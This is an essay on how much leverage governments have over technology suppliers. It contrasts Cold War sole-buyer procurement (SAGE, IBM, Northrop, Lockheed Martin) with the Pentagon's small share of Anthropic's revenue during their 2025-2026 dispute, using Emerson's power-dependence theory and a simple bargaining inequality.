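# State leverage over technology firms as sole buyer and as minor customer

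## What makes a customer powerful over a supplier

Governments buy much of their advanced technology from private firms and can use these purchases to influence what the firms build, whom they employ and what they keep secret. The extent of that influence depends a good deal on who else is buying. For much of the Cold War, the US government was nearly the only buyer of military aircraft, missiles and systems such as SAGE, the computerised air defence network of the 1950s, so the firms that made them had few other customers to turn to. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, earn almost all their money from businesses and private users, and the state is just one of their many customers.

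Two American firms are near opposite ends of this range. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, got 72 per cent of its 2025 sales from the US government, according to its *Form 10-K*, the yearly report that listed US companies file for investors. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) alone accounted for 63 per cent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a Pentagon agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years. That figure appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's later lawsuit against the department. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was taking in nearly $200 million a day.

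A monopsony is a market with one buyer, or with one so large that sellers cannot do without it. In the textbook case, the single buyer can hold the price down because its many sellers have no other outlet. In a bilateral monopoly, there is one buyer and one seller, so each depends on the other. The price falls somewhere between the least the seller will take and the most the buyer will pay, depending on how they bargain. The market for the F-35 is close to a bilateral monopoly. Lockheed Martin is the only seller, and although allied countries also buy the aircraft, the US government says it aims to acquire 2,456 of them.

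Customer share is the part of a firm's sales that goes to one customer. Leverage is the ability to make a firm do something it otherwise would not, by changing what it gains or loses. A large customer share often brings leverage, but either can exist without the other. A dominant buyer may find it hard to insist on anything if it has no second supplier, and a very small buyer may get its way because it controls something else the firm needs.

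### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out a general account of why this is so. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. Power, he argued, is a property of a relation between two parties. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A can potentially overcome, and he traced it to B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants the things that A controls. It shrinks as those things become easier to get elsewhere, and the cost of going elsewhere counts too. Since dependence can run both ways, he wrote the relation as a pair of equations:

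P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

The state's share of a firm's sales is a rough guide to how hard the firm would find it to replace the state's money. It does not show how hard the state would find it to replace the firm's product, and the firm's accounts contain nothing about that. Emerson held that two parties who depend equally on each other may each continue to exert deep control over the other, so large dependences on both sides do not cancel out. This fairly describes a government and the only maker of its main fighter aircraft.

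He also stressed that this kind of power is a potential. It becomes visible only when A asks for something that B does not want to give. Years of smooth dealings between a state and a supplier are therefore weak evidence of which would win a dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, but the relationship became strained only in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for terms that Anthropic disliked.

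Emerson argued that an unbalanced power relation tends to change, and he listed four ways it can move back towards balance. The weaker party can come to care less about what the stronger one offers, as when a supplier leaves the defence business, or can find it elsewhere, as when a supplier builds up civilian sales. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one, as when the state grows attached to a product, or can lose its alternatives, as when mergers leave the state with only one supplier. Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. A firm that rewrites its principles to suit its largest customer is more comfortable complying but just as exposed to the customer's next demand.

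### A test with four quantities

Emerson left open how wants and alternatives combine, and he offered no unit of measurement. For a firm, money can serve as a rough one. Suppose that the state makes a demand and threatens to stop buying, and perhaps to do more besides, if the firm refuses. The firm yields when

g + h > c

Here g is the firm's profit from the state's purchases, and c is the cost of complying. The term h is the value of whatever else the state can give or take away, such as export licences, subsidies, the facility clearance that lets a company handle classified information, or business from other firms that depend on the state. All three cover the same period, such as a year.

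The first term is profit rather than sales because a firm that loses a customer also stops paying to serve it. If the firm is short of capacity and can sell the freed capacity to another customer, g may be close to zero even on a large contract.

The inequality assumes that the firm believes the threat. Let k stand for what the state loses by carrying it out: the price of a replacement, the delay in switching, and whatever the armed forces cannot do in the meantime. Once the firm has refused, cutting it off no longer secures its compliance. The state mostly gains a warning to other suppliers and freedom from a vendor that it may no longer trust. If k is large relative to those benefits, the firm has reason to suspect a bluff. A slightly fuller version of the test includes p, the firm's estimate of the probability that the state will carry out the threat. The firm then yields when p(g + h)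 > c, and p falls as k rises. The warning can be very valuable to the state, though. The District Court concluded that officials had moved against Anthropic in 2026 out of a desire to make a public example of it, and a government with that aim may well carry out threats that look wasteful when compared with the value of a single contract.

Of the four quantities, c varies most from one demand to the next, mainly because some demands affect only the government's own version of a product and others also affect the versions sold to other customers. Anthropic built separate models for national security users, called Claude Gov, and gave them a looser usage policy (the terms that list what an AI company's models may not be used for). By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things. Concessions like these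 require some engineering and legal drafting, but they don't affect a bank or hospital that uses the commercial Claude.

A firm that changes every copy it sells to meet one customer's demand stakes its whole revenue on how its other customers react. In June 2026, for example, the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all its customers to be sure of complying (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Until the department lifted the restrictions, the cost of compliance included whatever the two models would have earned worldwide.

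The test is a fairly severe simplification. It assumes that a firm has a single set of goals, when founders, staff and investors may want different things. It also covers only one demand at a time. A firm that expects each concession to invite another should add the later ones to c, but nobody can estimate those with confidence.

Convictions are the hardest factor to fit into this test. During the negotiations of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on Pentagon use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on the mass surveillance of Americans. It said that giving these up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The demand concerned only the government's version, so by the reasoning above c should have been small, but evidently it was not. One can include a principle in c as a very large number, but if the only evidence for that number is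 the firm's refusal, the test doesn't explain the refusal. The test is most useful for comparing things that have a price.

### The test with real figures

Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* gives sales of $75.0 billion and an operating margin of 9.0 per cent for its business segments. The US government's 72 per cent share of sales is about $54 billion. If that work earns the average margin, g is roughly $4.9 billion a year out of a segment operating profit of $6.7 billion. Much of the remaining business belongs in h because Washington has influence over it too. Lockheed Martin's foreign sales are subject to US export restrictions, and some foreign governments buy through the US government.

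The July 2025 agreement is worth about $100 million a year to Anthropic if the Pentagon spends the full amount at an even pace. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it signed the agreement, and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those are yearly rates of about $5.5 billion and $67.8 billion. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026) reports both quarterly figures from the company's amended filing for its stock market listing.

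| Firm and period | Sales at a yearly rate | State purchases counted | Customer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, 2025 | $75.0 billion | $54 billion, all US government | 72% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $5.5 billion | up to $0.1 billion, one agreement | up to 1.8% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67.8 billion | up to $0.1 billion, one agreement | up to 0.15% |

The agreement's share of Anthropic's revenue fell to a twelfth of its former size in one year, while the agreement's ceiling did not change. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic had found what it wanted elsewhere, so the Pentagon's spending gave it less power over Anthropic without the Pentagon having decided anything. Using a single quarter of a fast-growing company's revenue as the base exaggerates the drop a little. Nine months of the agreement come to 0.23 per cent of Anthropic's actual revenue of $33.24 billion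 over the first nine months of 2026.

In the table, Lockheed Martin's figure covers everything the US government bought, whereas Anthropic's is the ceiling of one agreement. Claude also reached the Pentagon through partner companies' platforms and defence contractors, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to supply all three branches of government. A court declaration by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gives a better upper bound. He said that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Department of Defense work alone was at risk, as quoted in Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. Even $900 million would be less than 2 per cent of the year's sales if fourth-quarter sales matched the third quarter's.

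The agreement is worth even less to Anthropic in profit than in sales. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so at that average rate $100 million of sales yields $15 million a year. That margin excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges. With them included, the company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing capacity bought at short notice. A company in that position might even save money by losing a customer if it could pass that customer's computing capacity to others. g could therefore be anywhere from about zero to some tens of millions of dollars, and it cannot exceed $100 million.

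OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, a government customer that spent $100 million a year would make up 0.25 per cent of sales. This share is not strictly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own portion in some channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The same article gives OpenAI an adjusted operating margin of minus 109 per cent. When a company is losing this much money, its average margin can't be used to estimate g, and sales give only an upper limit.

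Customer share also shows how much commercial damage a firm will accept to keep the state's business. Let s be the state's share of sales, and suppose that the firm earns the same margin on everything it sells. If complying with a demand would drive away a fraction x of its other sales, and h is zero, the firm does better to refuse once

x > s / (1 − s)

For Lockheed Martin the right-hand side is about 2.6. Since x cannot be more than 1, the company would lose less revenue by losing every other customer than by losing the US government. The same holds for any firm that sells more than half its output to one buyer. For Anthropic the threshold was 1.8 per cent when it signed and about 0.15 per cent a year later. By then, a demand that drove away customers accounting for 0.2 per cent of its commercial revenue would have cost it more than the whole agreement brought in.

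Because g was so small, most of what the state could do to Anthropic lay in h. On 27 February 2026 the President ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier's product out of covered government systems and contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also barred defence contractors from any business with the company. The District Court recorded Anthropic's fear that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Two billion dollars, the smallest sum that fits the phrase, is twenty times the yearly value of the July 2025 agreement and more than a tenth of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, when quarterly revenue was about $4.7 billion.

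Anthropic gave that estimate while asking a judge for relief, so it had a motive to put the number high. The estimate was also never fully tested, because the court suspended the measures on 26 March. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's later prospectus warned investors, in vaguer terms, that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Even if the true loss were a quarter of the lowest reading of the estimate, h would still be several times g.

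The evidence conflicts on how hard it would be for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, which would make it hard to cut off. But Hegseth had told the company in February that the department had many other vendors. The department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after banning it, which fits the *Complaint*'s account better. Dropping Lockheed Martin would plainly be expensive, because a government that cancels a contract for its own convenience generally repays the costs incurred so far plus a profit, and it would then have to find another fighter jet.

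### Where four views of leverage place the weight

Disagreements about how much leverage a minor customer has are often about which of these quantities decides the outcome. The view that a small buyer can still set terms by contract depends on c being small. If a demand applies only to the government's own copies, a few million dollars of profit may be enough to get the supplier to agree. This is easier when a rival vendor is ready to accept, because that also lowers k.

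People who think the state's real power lies outside its purchases emphasize h. They accept the figure of 0.15 per cent but consider it irrelevant, because the same government that signs the contract also licenses exports and can frighten off a supplier's other customers.

Supporters of legislation have in mind demands that apply to every copy of a model, where c, the supplier's cost of complying, is larger than any plausible contract could cover. A statute raises h, the supplier's loss from refusing, by adding a penalty. It also lowers c, because competitors are bound by the same law and the supplier no longer loses customers to a rival that did not comply.

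The view that the state now depends on the firms is based on k and on the second of Emerson's equations. If the armed forces cannot easily replace a model, the company that makes it can take their threat to stop buying less seriously and make demands of its own.

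## How the Pentagon controlled suppliers that had no other buyer

In 1953 the US government bought 94 per cent of the aerospace products and services that American aerospace companies sold. The figure comes from *Monopsony* (1973), a report that the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, commissioned to draw attention to the government's power over its members. By 1971 the share had fallen to 78 per cent as civilian sales grew.

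SAGE, the air defence network from the same years, is a good example of how a sole buyer operates, although its main supplier depended less on the government than most aircraft makers did.

### SAGE and the people who built it

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Bombers could fly low enough to pass undetected between the widely spaced American radars, and the only remedy at the time was to put many more radars close together. Somebody then had to combine their reports fast enough to direct a defence. In the SAGE air-defence network, radars sent their reports over telephone lines to a regional direction centre, where a computer calculated each aircraft's track. Operators identified aircraft on their screens and assigned fighters or missile batteries to them, and the computer kept sending the fighters new target positions. By 1963 the network had 24 direction centres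 and three higher-level combat centres, according to Lincoln Laboratory's own history.

No company sold a computer that could do this. George Valley, the MIT physicist who led the Air Force's study of the problem, telephoned several manufacturers, but they took him for a crackpot. The Air Force therefore asked MIT to set up a laboratory, and MIT's president, James Killian, agreed only after a six-month study endorsed the plan. The new Lincoln Laboratory designed the system and tested it with Whirlwind, an experimental MIT computer. The laboratory's staff then graded IBM, Remington Rand and Raytheon on personnel, facilities and experience, and in October 1952 they chose IBM to help turn Whirlwind into a machine that a factory could reproduce.

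Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, handled building construction and helped the Air Force manage the purchase. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, took on the programming in 1955. Its programming division soon outgrew the rest of RAND and broke away in late 1956 as the non-profit System Development Corporation. IBM's company history puts the total cost at about $8 billion, the usual estimate.

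The Air Force controlled the money and chose between designs. In February 1952 its civilian head promised MIT whatever funding the work required. The Air Force was also paying the University of Michigan to develop a rival system, but in May 1953 it decided to phase that system out in favour of the one from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A year later it set up an office to buy the network, and in March 1955 it issued a 300-page Operational Plan, written jointly with Lincoln, that specified the equipment, the staff and how they would work together. Most of these dates come from *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a Lincoln engineer's memoir.

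Robert Everett, one of the leaders of the design work, recalls in his foreword to Jacobs's memoir that IBM worked under Lincoln's "overall technical direction". In practice, he and his colleagues drove to IBM's plant in Poughkeepsie every week and argued about the design. Lincoln had no legal authority over the many other contractors and agencies, so its staff analysed the problems, proposed solutions and called everybody together to agree. Everett thought this worked because everyone wanted the problems solved and nobody else wanted responsibility for the whole system. The Air Force could order a result, but it relied on outside engineers to work out what to order, and those engineers had to persuade the contractors and agencies.

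In September 1956 the Air Force asked MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to manage the task of connecting interceptors and missiles to the SAGE network, and Lincoln declined. The job would have doubled the laboratory's size, which MIT did not want. The other contractors that the Air Force approached were uninterested or unsuitable. In 1958 the Air Force and MIT created a non-profit company, MITRE, to do the work, and 485 Lincoln employees moved to it. MIT could refuse because its teaching and research did not depend on the contract. MITRE and the System Development Corporation owed their existence to SAGE, so they were closer to being captive suppliers than IBM was.

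### How far IBM depended on SAGE

Between 1952 and 1955, the SAGE programme brought in 80 per cent of IBM's computing revenue. By 1958 more than 7,000 IBM employees were working on it.

Estimates of what IBM earned in total differ widely. *History of Computing #1*, from the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, gives about $500 million, while IBM's history mentions 56 computers at $30 million each, or $1.68 billion. IBM also had a large business in punched-card and office machines. Spread evenly over eight years, the estimates come to about $63 million and $210 million a year, or 6 and 21 per cent of IBM's 1957 revenue from all sources, which was $1 billion.

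The threshold formula from the previous section then gives 7 per cent on the low estimate and 27 per cent on the high one. If a demand from the Air Force had driven away a larger share of IBM's other sales than that, IBM would have earned more by giving up SAGE. The company as a whole did not depend on the state, although its computer business did.

IBM wanted the SAGE contract for the technology as well as the revenue. Its president, Thomas Watson Jr., wrote that he had worked harder to win it than for any other sale in his life. Only the Air Force could offer IBM a place in the most advanced computer project of the day. Magnetic-core memory, which the Whirlwind team had developed to make the computer reliable, went into IBM's commercial 704 machine in 1955, and the Sabre airline reservation system later drew on SAGE. But what IBM learned from the project also helped it win civilian customers,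 which made it less dependent on the Air Force.

### Northrop with and without a government contract

Northrop, an aircraft maker with little civilian business, was much closer to a captive supplier. In the 1950s it developed the Snark, an intercontinental cruise missile, for the Air Force. *Sustaining Critical Sectors of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Watts and Harrison 2011) reprints a 1959 RAND comparison of early and later cost estimates, in which the estimate for one missile programme had grown to 57.6 times the original. Andrew Marshall, who co-wrote the comparison, recalled that this was probably the Snark. Two researchers adjusted the ratio for inflation and for changes in the number ordered, and got 14.7 and 6.4. The Air Force kept paying for the missile, which the government retired in 1961, within months of its becoming fully operational.

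In the 1980s Northrop tried to do without a Pentagon contract, spending about $1.2 billion of its own money on the F-20, a fighter for export. Northrop expected Washington to keep the more capable F-16 out of many foreign markets, and the plan failed when the Reagan administration decided to sell F-16s abroad. Northrop built three F-20s and bore the loss, because the government had not cancelled any order and so owed it nothing.

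The F-20 illustrates why a dissatisfied supplier could not simply find other buyers. The other buyers for a fighter were foreign governments, and the US government decided what American firms could sell them. Moving into civilian products was also difficult. The Aerospace Industries Association pointed out that its members employed highly specialised engineers, built small numbers of very expensive products, and often had no sales network for ordinary customers.

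### What the contracts let the state see and order

Because suppliers had so much to lose by leaving, they accepted terms that few private customers could have obtained. Regulations required most of these terms in every contract of a given type, so a firm could rarely bargain over them.

The state used written specifications to control what its suppliers made. In most markets, sellers decide what to offer and buyers choose among the products. Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, a study of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial products, observed that the government makes the basic product decisions for weapons. Bidding also showed officials their suppliers' ideas, and agencies sometimes copied a technical approach from one firm's proposal into the next version of the requirements, where every competitor could see it. Proposals were also expensive. The winner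 of the space shuttle contract had used about $40 million and 500 people to produce some 4,000 pages of specifications.

Once work had begun, the changes clause let the government order alterations within the scope of the contract. The government had to pay for them, but the contractor had to continue with the work as changed. Firms also used the clause to their advantage, bidding below their expected costs in the hope of recovering the loss through later changes, when they no longer had a competitor.

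Cost-reimbursement contracts gave the Pentagon access to its suppliers' accounts. The United States relied almost entirely on fixed-price contracts during the Second World War, as Wang notes in *Cost Efficiency of Defense Procurement*. Afterwards it shifted towards repaying the contractor's costs plus a fee, especially in early development, because nobody could estimate the cost of an untried weapon well enough to set a price in advance. Government auditors checked what the firm had spent, and officials could refuse to repay items they thought improper or unnecessary. Peck and Scherer, quoted by Watts and Harrison, describe these audits, which involve the government in a firm's internal management, as a form of control that ordinary buyers lack.

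Officials negotiating a fixed price with a single supplier had no rival bid to compare it with, and only the supplier knew its likely costs. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 required contractors to submit cost data before negotiating most large contracts without price competition, and to certify that the data were accurate, complete and current. If the data proved defective, the government could reduce the price afterwards.

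The armed services also stationed officers and civilian specialists in the larger factories to inspect work in progress, follow the schedule and decide whether to accept finished equipment. They could learn of a delay or a faulty part without waiting for the company to report it. The government owned some of the factories itself. Lockheed Martin, for example, assembles the F-35 at the Air Force's Plant 4 in Fort Worth. Using a government-owned plant saves the contractor capital, but it limits what else the firm can do with the site and leaves it with fewer assets to take with it if it quits defence work.

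The government also had two powers over suppliers' profits. Under the Renegotiation Act of 1951, a federal board reviewed a contractor's combined defence profits for the year and could recover whatever it judged excessive, until this authority lapsed in 1976. The government could also terminate a contract for its own convenience, even if the contractor was not at fault, without owing the profits the firm had expected on the unfinished work.

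The Aerospace Industries Association concluded from this that suppliers were nearly powerless and badly paid. It had an interest in saying so, and the evidence on profits weakens its case. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined a Pentagon profit study in the 1980s and found that contractors had earned substantially more than the study calculated, so extensive rights to inspect a company evidently did not guarantee a low price.

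### How a facility clearance works

The Pentagon controlled secrecy through the facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may handle classified information. The current rules, in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect in 2021 and replaced an earlier Pentagon manual.

A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. A government agency or a contractor that already holds one must sponsor it and show that it needs access to classified information for particular work. The company must be organised under US law and sign an agreement that binds it to the security rules and gives the government the right to inspect.

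The government next checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company reports its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If a foreign party could affect its management or gain access to secrets, the government withholds the clearance until the company has dealt with the risk. For a small foreign holding without a seat on the board, a formal resolution by the directors may be enough. A foreign owner with real control may have to accept government-approved outside directors who are US citizens. In the strictest arrangements, the owner hands nearly all its say in running the business to American proxies or trustees.

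The government also vets individuals. The company's most senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme must all hold personal clearances. Other employees need one only if their work involves classified information. The company nominates people for clearance, but the government investigates their backgrounds and decides whether to clear them. Even cleared employees may see only the classified information their jobs require. The state can therefore keep a particular engineer off a classified project, although it has no general power to decide whom the company hires.

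The duties last as long as the clearance. The company must report changes in ownership, suspicious contacts, lost documents and any information that casts doubt on a cleared employee. It inspects itself every year, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also reviews Pentagon contractors. If the agency finds serious failings, it can suspend the company's eligibility for new classified work or revoke the clearance, which could force a firm with no other business to close.

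Secrecy rules of this kind also affected universities and researchers. Killian wanted Lincoln Laboratory off the MIT campus because he thought classified research was incompatible with a university's duty to publish, and the laboratory moved to a site beside an airfield outside Boston. Peck and Scherer had to submit everything they wrote to a Pentagon security office in return for access to classified programme records.

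### What the controls did for cost

The RAND comparison covers 18 Air Force programmes of the 1950s, probably including the Snark. It divides later cost estimates by early ones, so a ratio of 2.0 means the estimate doubled. Two researchers each used their own methods to adjust for inflation and changes in quantity.

| Type of programme | Number | Average ratio, first researcher | Average ratio, second researcher |
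|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Bombers | 3 | 3.37 | 2.67 |
| Missiles | 6 | 6.38 | 4.05 |
| All | 18 | 3.58 | 2.67 |

Even on the lower estimate, the average programme cost well over twice what officials had first expected, at a time when the government bought nine-tenths of the industry's aerospace output. For comparison, Watts and Harrison calculated an average ratio of 1.40 for 20 programmes in 2010, and cost growth across all 101 major programmes was 22 per cent. They suggest that costs grew more in the 1950s because the programmes included the first long-range missiles and other machines of kinds that nobody had built before, so the cost-data law and the audits may not explain the improvement. The table fits this explanation, since costs grew most for missiles, the newest technology, and least for fighters.

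A sole buyer may also care about other things more than cost. The armed services usually wanted the most advanced performance they could get, and they tended to choose it over a lower price when the two conflicted. The government was legally a single customer, but in Peck and Scherer's words it spoke with "many different and discordant" voices. Officials competing for a share of the budget have a reason to believe low estimates, and so do contractors. Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, therefore treats conflicts of interest within government, as well as those between government and firms, as part of the procurement problem.

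### When one buyer faces one seller

The government had the most bargaining power before it chose a supplier, when several companies needed the work and officials could play them off against each other. *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) describes how two firms usually compete to develop a weapon, and the winner then builds it in yearly batches, generally without a competitor, for as long as 20 years. The economist Jacques Gansler estimated in 1980 that the Pentagon awarded well over 90 per cent of defence contract dollars without price competition.

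The state's own loss from carrying out its threat (k in the previous section's test) jumps once development is complete. The F-22 fighter cost more than $24 billion to develop, or about $130 million for each of the 187 aircraft the Air Force received. An official who wanted to replace the fighter's maker would have had to find a comparable sum and wait years for the new aircraft.

The state could still buy fewer units. This was a serious threat because companies usually earn their best profits late in a programme, for reasons that much of Rogerson's work explains. Suppose an aircraft costs $100 million to make and the agreed price is $110 million. If the manufacturer cuts the cost to $95 million, its profit rises from $10 million to $15 million until officials adjust the price to the new cost, typically one or two years later. Rogerson's *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy*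 (1992) describes such extra profits as a prize for innovation, for which companies compete at the design stage.

A supplier that is rewarded batch by batch has a reason to keep the Pentagon satisfied until the last delivery. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) describes a similar incentive in government research contracts, which often carry an implicit promise of later purchases without competition. Dominy and colleagues consider such incentives more effective than direct supervision, which is expensive and is hampered by the contractor's greater knowledge of the technology. They compare weapons that the Pentagon buys in yearly batches with satellites, where one contract often covers both development and production, so the Pentagon has less future business to withhold. In their case studies, satellite makers tended to promise radical innovations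 on schedules they could not meet. These few cases suggest that the Pentagon got more of its leverage from future orders than from its inspectors.

Buying fewer units raises the cost of each one. When the government cut its planned purchase of B-2 bombers from 132 to 21, the cost per aircraft rose by almost $1 billion, because the development cost was spread over far fewer bombers. A second supplier can restore some competition, and the Air Force saved about 21 per cent over the life of the F-16's engines by paying for two competing designs. A second supplier is harder to justify when orders are smaller. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates opposed a second engine for the F-35 because it would have cost another $2.9 billion before any competition could begin, with no certain savings.

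Mergers that the Pentagon helped bring about weakened the government's position further. A sole buyer can push prices down most easily when its suppliers have idle factories, and defence companies had a great many when the Cold War ended. At a dinner in 1993, Pentagon leaders told the heads of more than a dozen of these companies that it was up to them to deal with the idle capacity. Many merged or left the business. In a 2022 report, *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, the Pentagon counted five prime contractors in aerospace and defence, down from 51 in the 1990s. The number of companies making tactical missiles had fallen from 13 to three, and those making fixed-wing military aircraft from eight to three.

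A sole buyer can even lose its last supplier by ordering too little. Britain began work on a new class of nuclear attack submarine in 1997 and discovered some years later that no British company still had all the skills needed to design and build it. Britain had to bring in the American firm Electric Boat. A civilian manufacturer might have maintained such skills by working for other customers, but there were no other customers for nuclear attack submarines.

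### Who answered for the risks

The Pentagon used specifications, audits and clearances to control performance, cost and secrecy. Such control is separable in principle from responsibility for what happens if the technology fails or turns out to be useless. During the Cold War the Pentagon generally had both, because it was the only user as well as the only buyer.

Part of the risk was financial. Peck and Scherer argued that advanced weapons cost too much and involved too much uncertainty for private firms to finance their development. The state therefore had to pay for failures, such as the Snark, as well as successes. It also risked ordering the wrong thing. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat to the United States had shifted from bombers to missiles. IBM had delivered the computers the Air Force ordered,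 and the Air Force was left with a network built to counter bombers.

The people who operated the equipment faced most of the physical danger. The Air Force extended the warning network out to sea by putting radar stations on steel platforms in the Atlantic, as Lincoln had suggested. A winter storm destroyed one of them on 15 January 1961 and killed all 28 airmen and civilian contractors on board.

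Secrecy could make it harder to determine who was at fault when a project failed. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney cancelled the Navy's A-12 stealth aircraft in January 1991, and the government demanded $1.35 billion back from General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, arguing that they had failed to perform. The companies replied that the Air Force had withheld what it had learned about stealth in earlier secret programmes. One court agreed and awarded them $1.2 billion, but a higher court overturned that decision. The Supreme Court sent the case back again in 2011, and the parties settled in 2014.

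In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court tied liability for design defects to control over the design. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash because, his family argued, the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The court ruled that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It reasoned that choosing a design, which involved balancing safety against military effectiveness, was the government's decision. A company that designs a product on its own initiative and sells it to the public cannot use this defence.

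## The view that a small buyer can still set the terms by contract

Some officials and commentators think the state can get what it needs from AI companies by writing better contracts, even though it provides little of their revenue. After the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that "you can't put the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one company's hands, as Toh and Mullins report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). Chuck Flint, who runs the advocacy group Coalition for Affordability and Prosperity, blamed the dispute on terms nobody had settled beforehand. "Contracting frameworks should define control, access, and dispute resolution before signing," Flint wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026). On this view, companies that won't let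 the customer control its data, infrastructure and uses of the technology probably shouldn't run federal AI systems, and others will replace them.

There are four main reasons to think a vendor would agree. The first is that the General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of many agencies, so a company that rejects its terms can lose all of them as customers at once. The second is that only the government can allow a model onto its classified networks. The state is still the only buyer of classified work, though an AI company can survive without that work, as Northrop could not.

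Official approval may also reassure other buyers, such as banks that worry about security, but the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic feared that a government blacklisting would drive customers away, which suggests that customers notice the state's opinion, but not that a favourable opinion attracts many new ones. A main contractor also often has to pass the government's terms down to its subcontractors, so the state can reach companies with which it has no contract. In the test set out earlier, bulk buying and classified work raise g, the profit at stake. Reassurance and pass-down terms add to h, because they put business with other customers at risk.

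### How the government buys AI

The terms depend heavily on how an agency buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* Most of these routes come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts.

| Route | Terms at the outset | Room to change them |
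|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (Part 12 of the regulation) | The vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy | The government can ask for wider rights, often at extra cost |
| AI features added to an existing software licence | Those of the existing agreement | Little, unless the agency reopens the whole agreement |
| GSA schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts | Those that GSA agreed with the vendor | An agency placing an order can change little |
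| Negotiated contract (Part 15) | Terms tailored to the purchase | Wide, but the process is slow |
| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the two sides negotiate, outside the regulation | Wide for both sides |
| Resale through a prime contractor or cloud firm | Those of two separate contracts | Depends on what the reseller agreed with each side |

Government agencies usually acquire AI through commercial purchase. The vendor does not have to give the government broader rights than it gives other customers, so its usage policy applies to an agency by default, much as it would to a hospital. When Anthropic wanted to restrict the Pentagon's use of Claude, it was asking for terms that software companies routinely get.

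In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each through other transaction agreements, which are mainly for research and prototypes. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop AI workflows for national security missions. A company can write its own restrictions into such an agreement, and the government can demand that there be none.

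Resale makes it harder to tell who can enforce which terms. Claude also runs on classified networks inside Maven Smart System, a product of the defence contractor Palantir. The Pentagon has a contract with Palantir, which has a separate one with Anthropic. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that in such cases the developer's agreement with the government may not fully determine how the armed forces use the model. The developer has to rely on the reseller to pass on its restrictions, and the government has to rely on the reseller to obtain the rights it wants.

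Even after a contract is signed, an official must grant an authorisation to operate before a model can go into service. This authorisation formally accepts the security risk of running the system on government networks. For cloud services, a government-wide programme called FedRAMP lets agencies reuse one another's security reviews. The review gives the state real leverage, since a company that fails it cannot sell its cloud service for that use. But it covers the protection of data and systems, and gives officials little say in how a company trains its models. An AI company can also avoid some of the review work by selling through a cloud firm whose platform has already passed.

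### The order to remove vendors' restrictions

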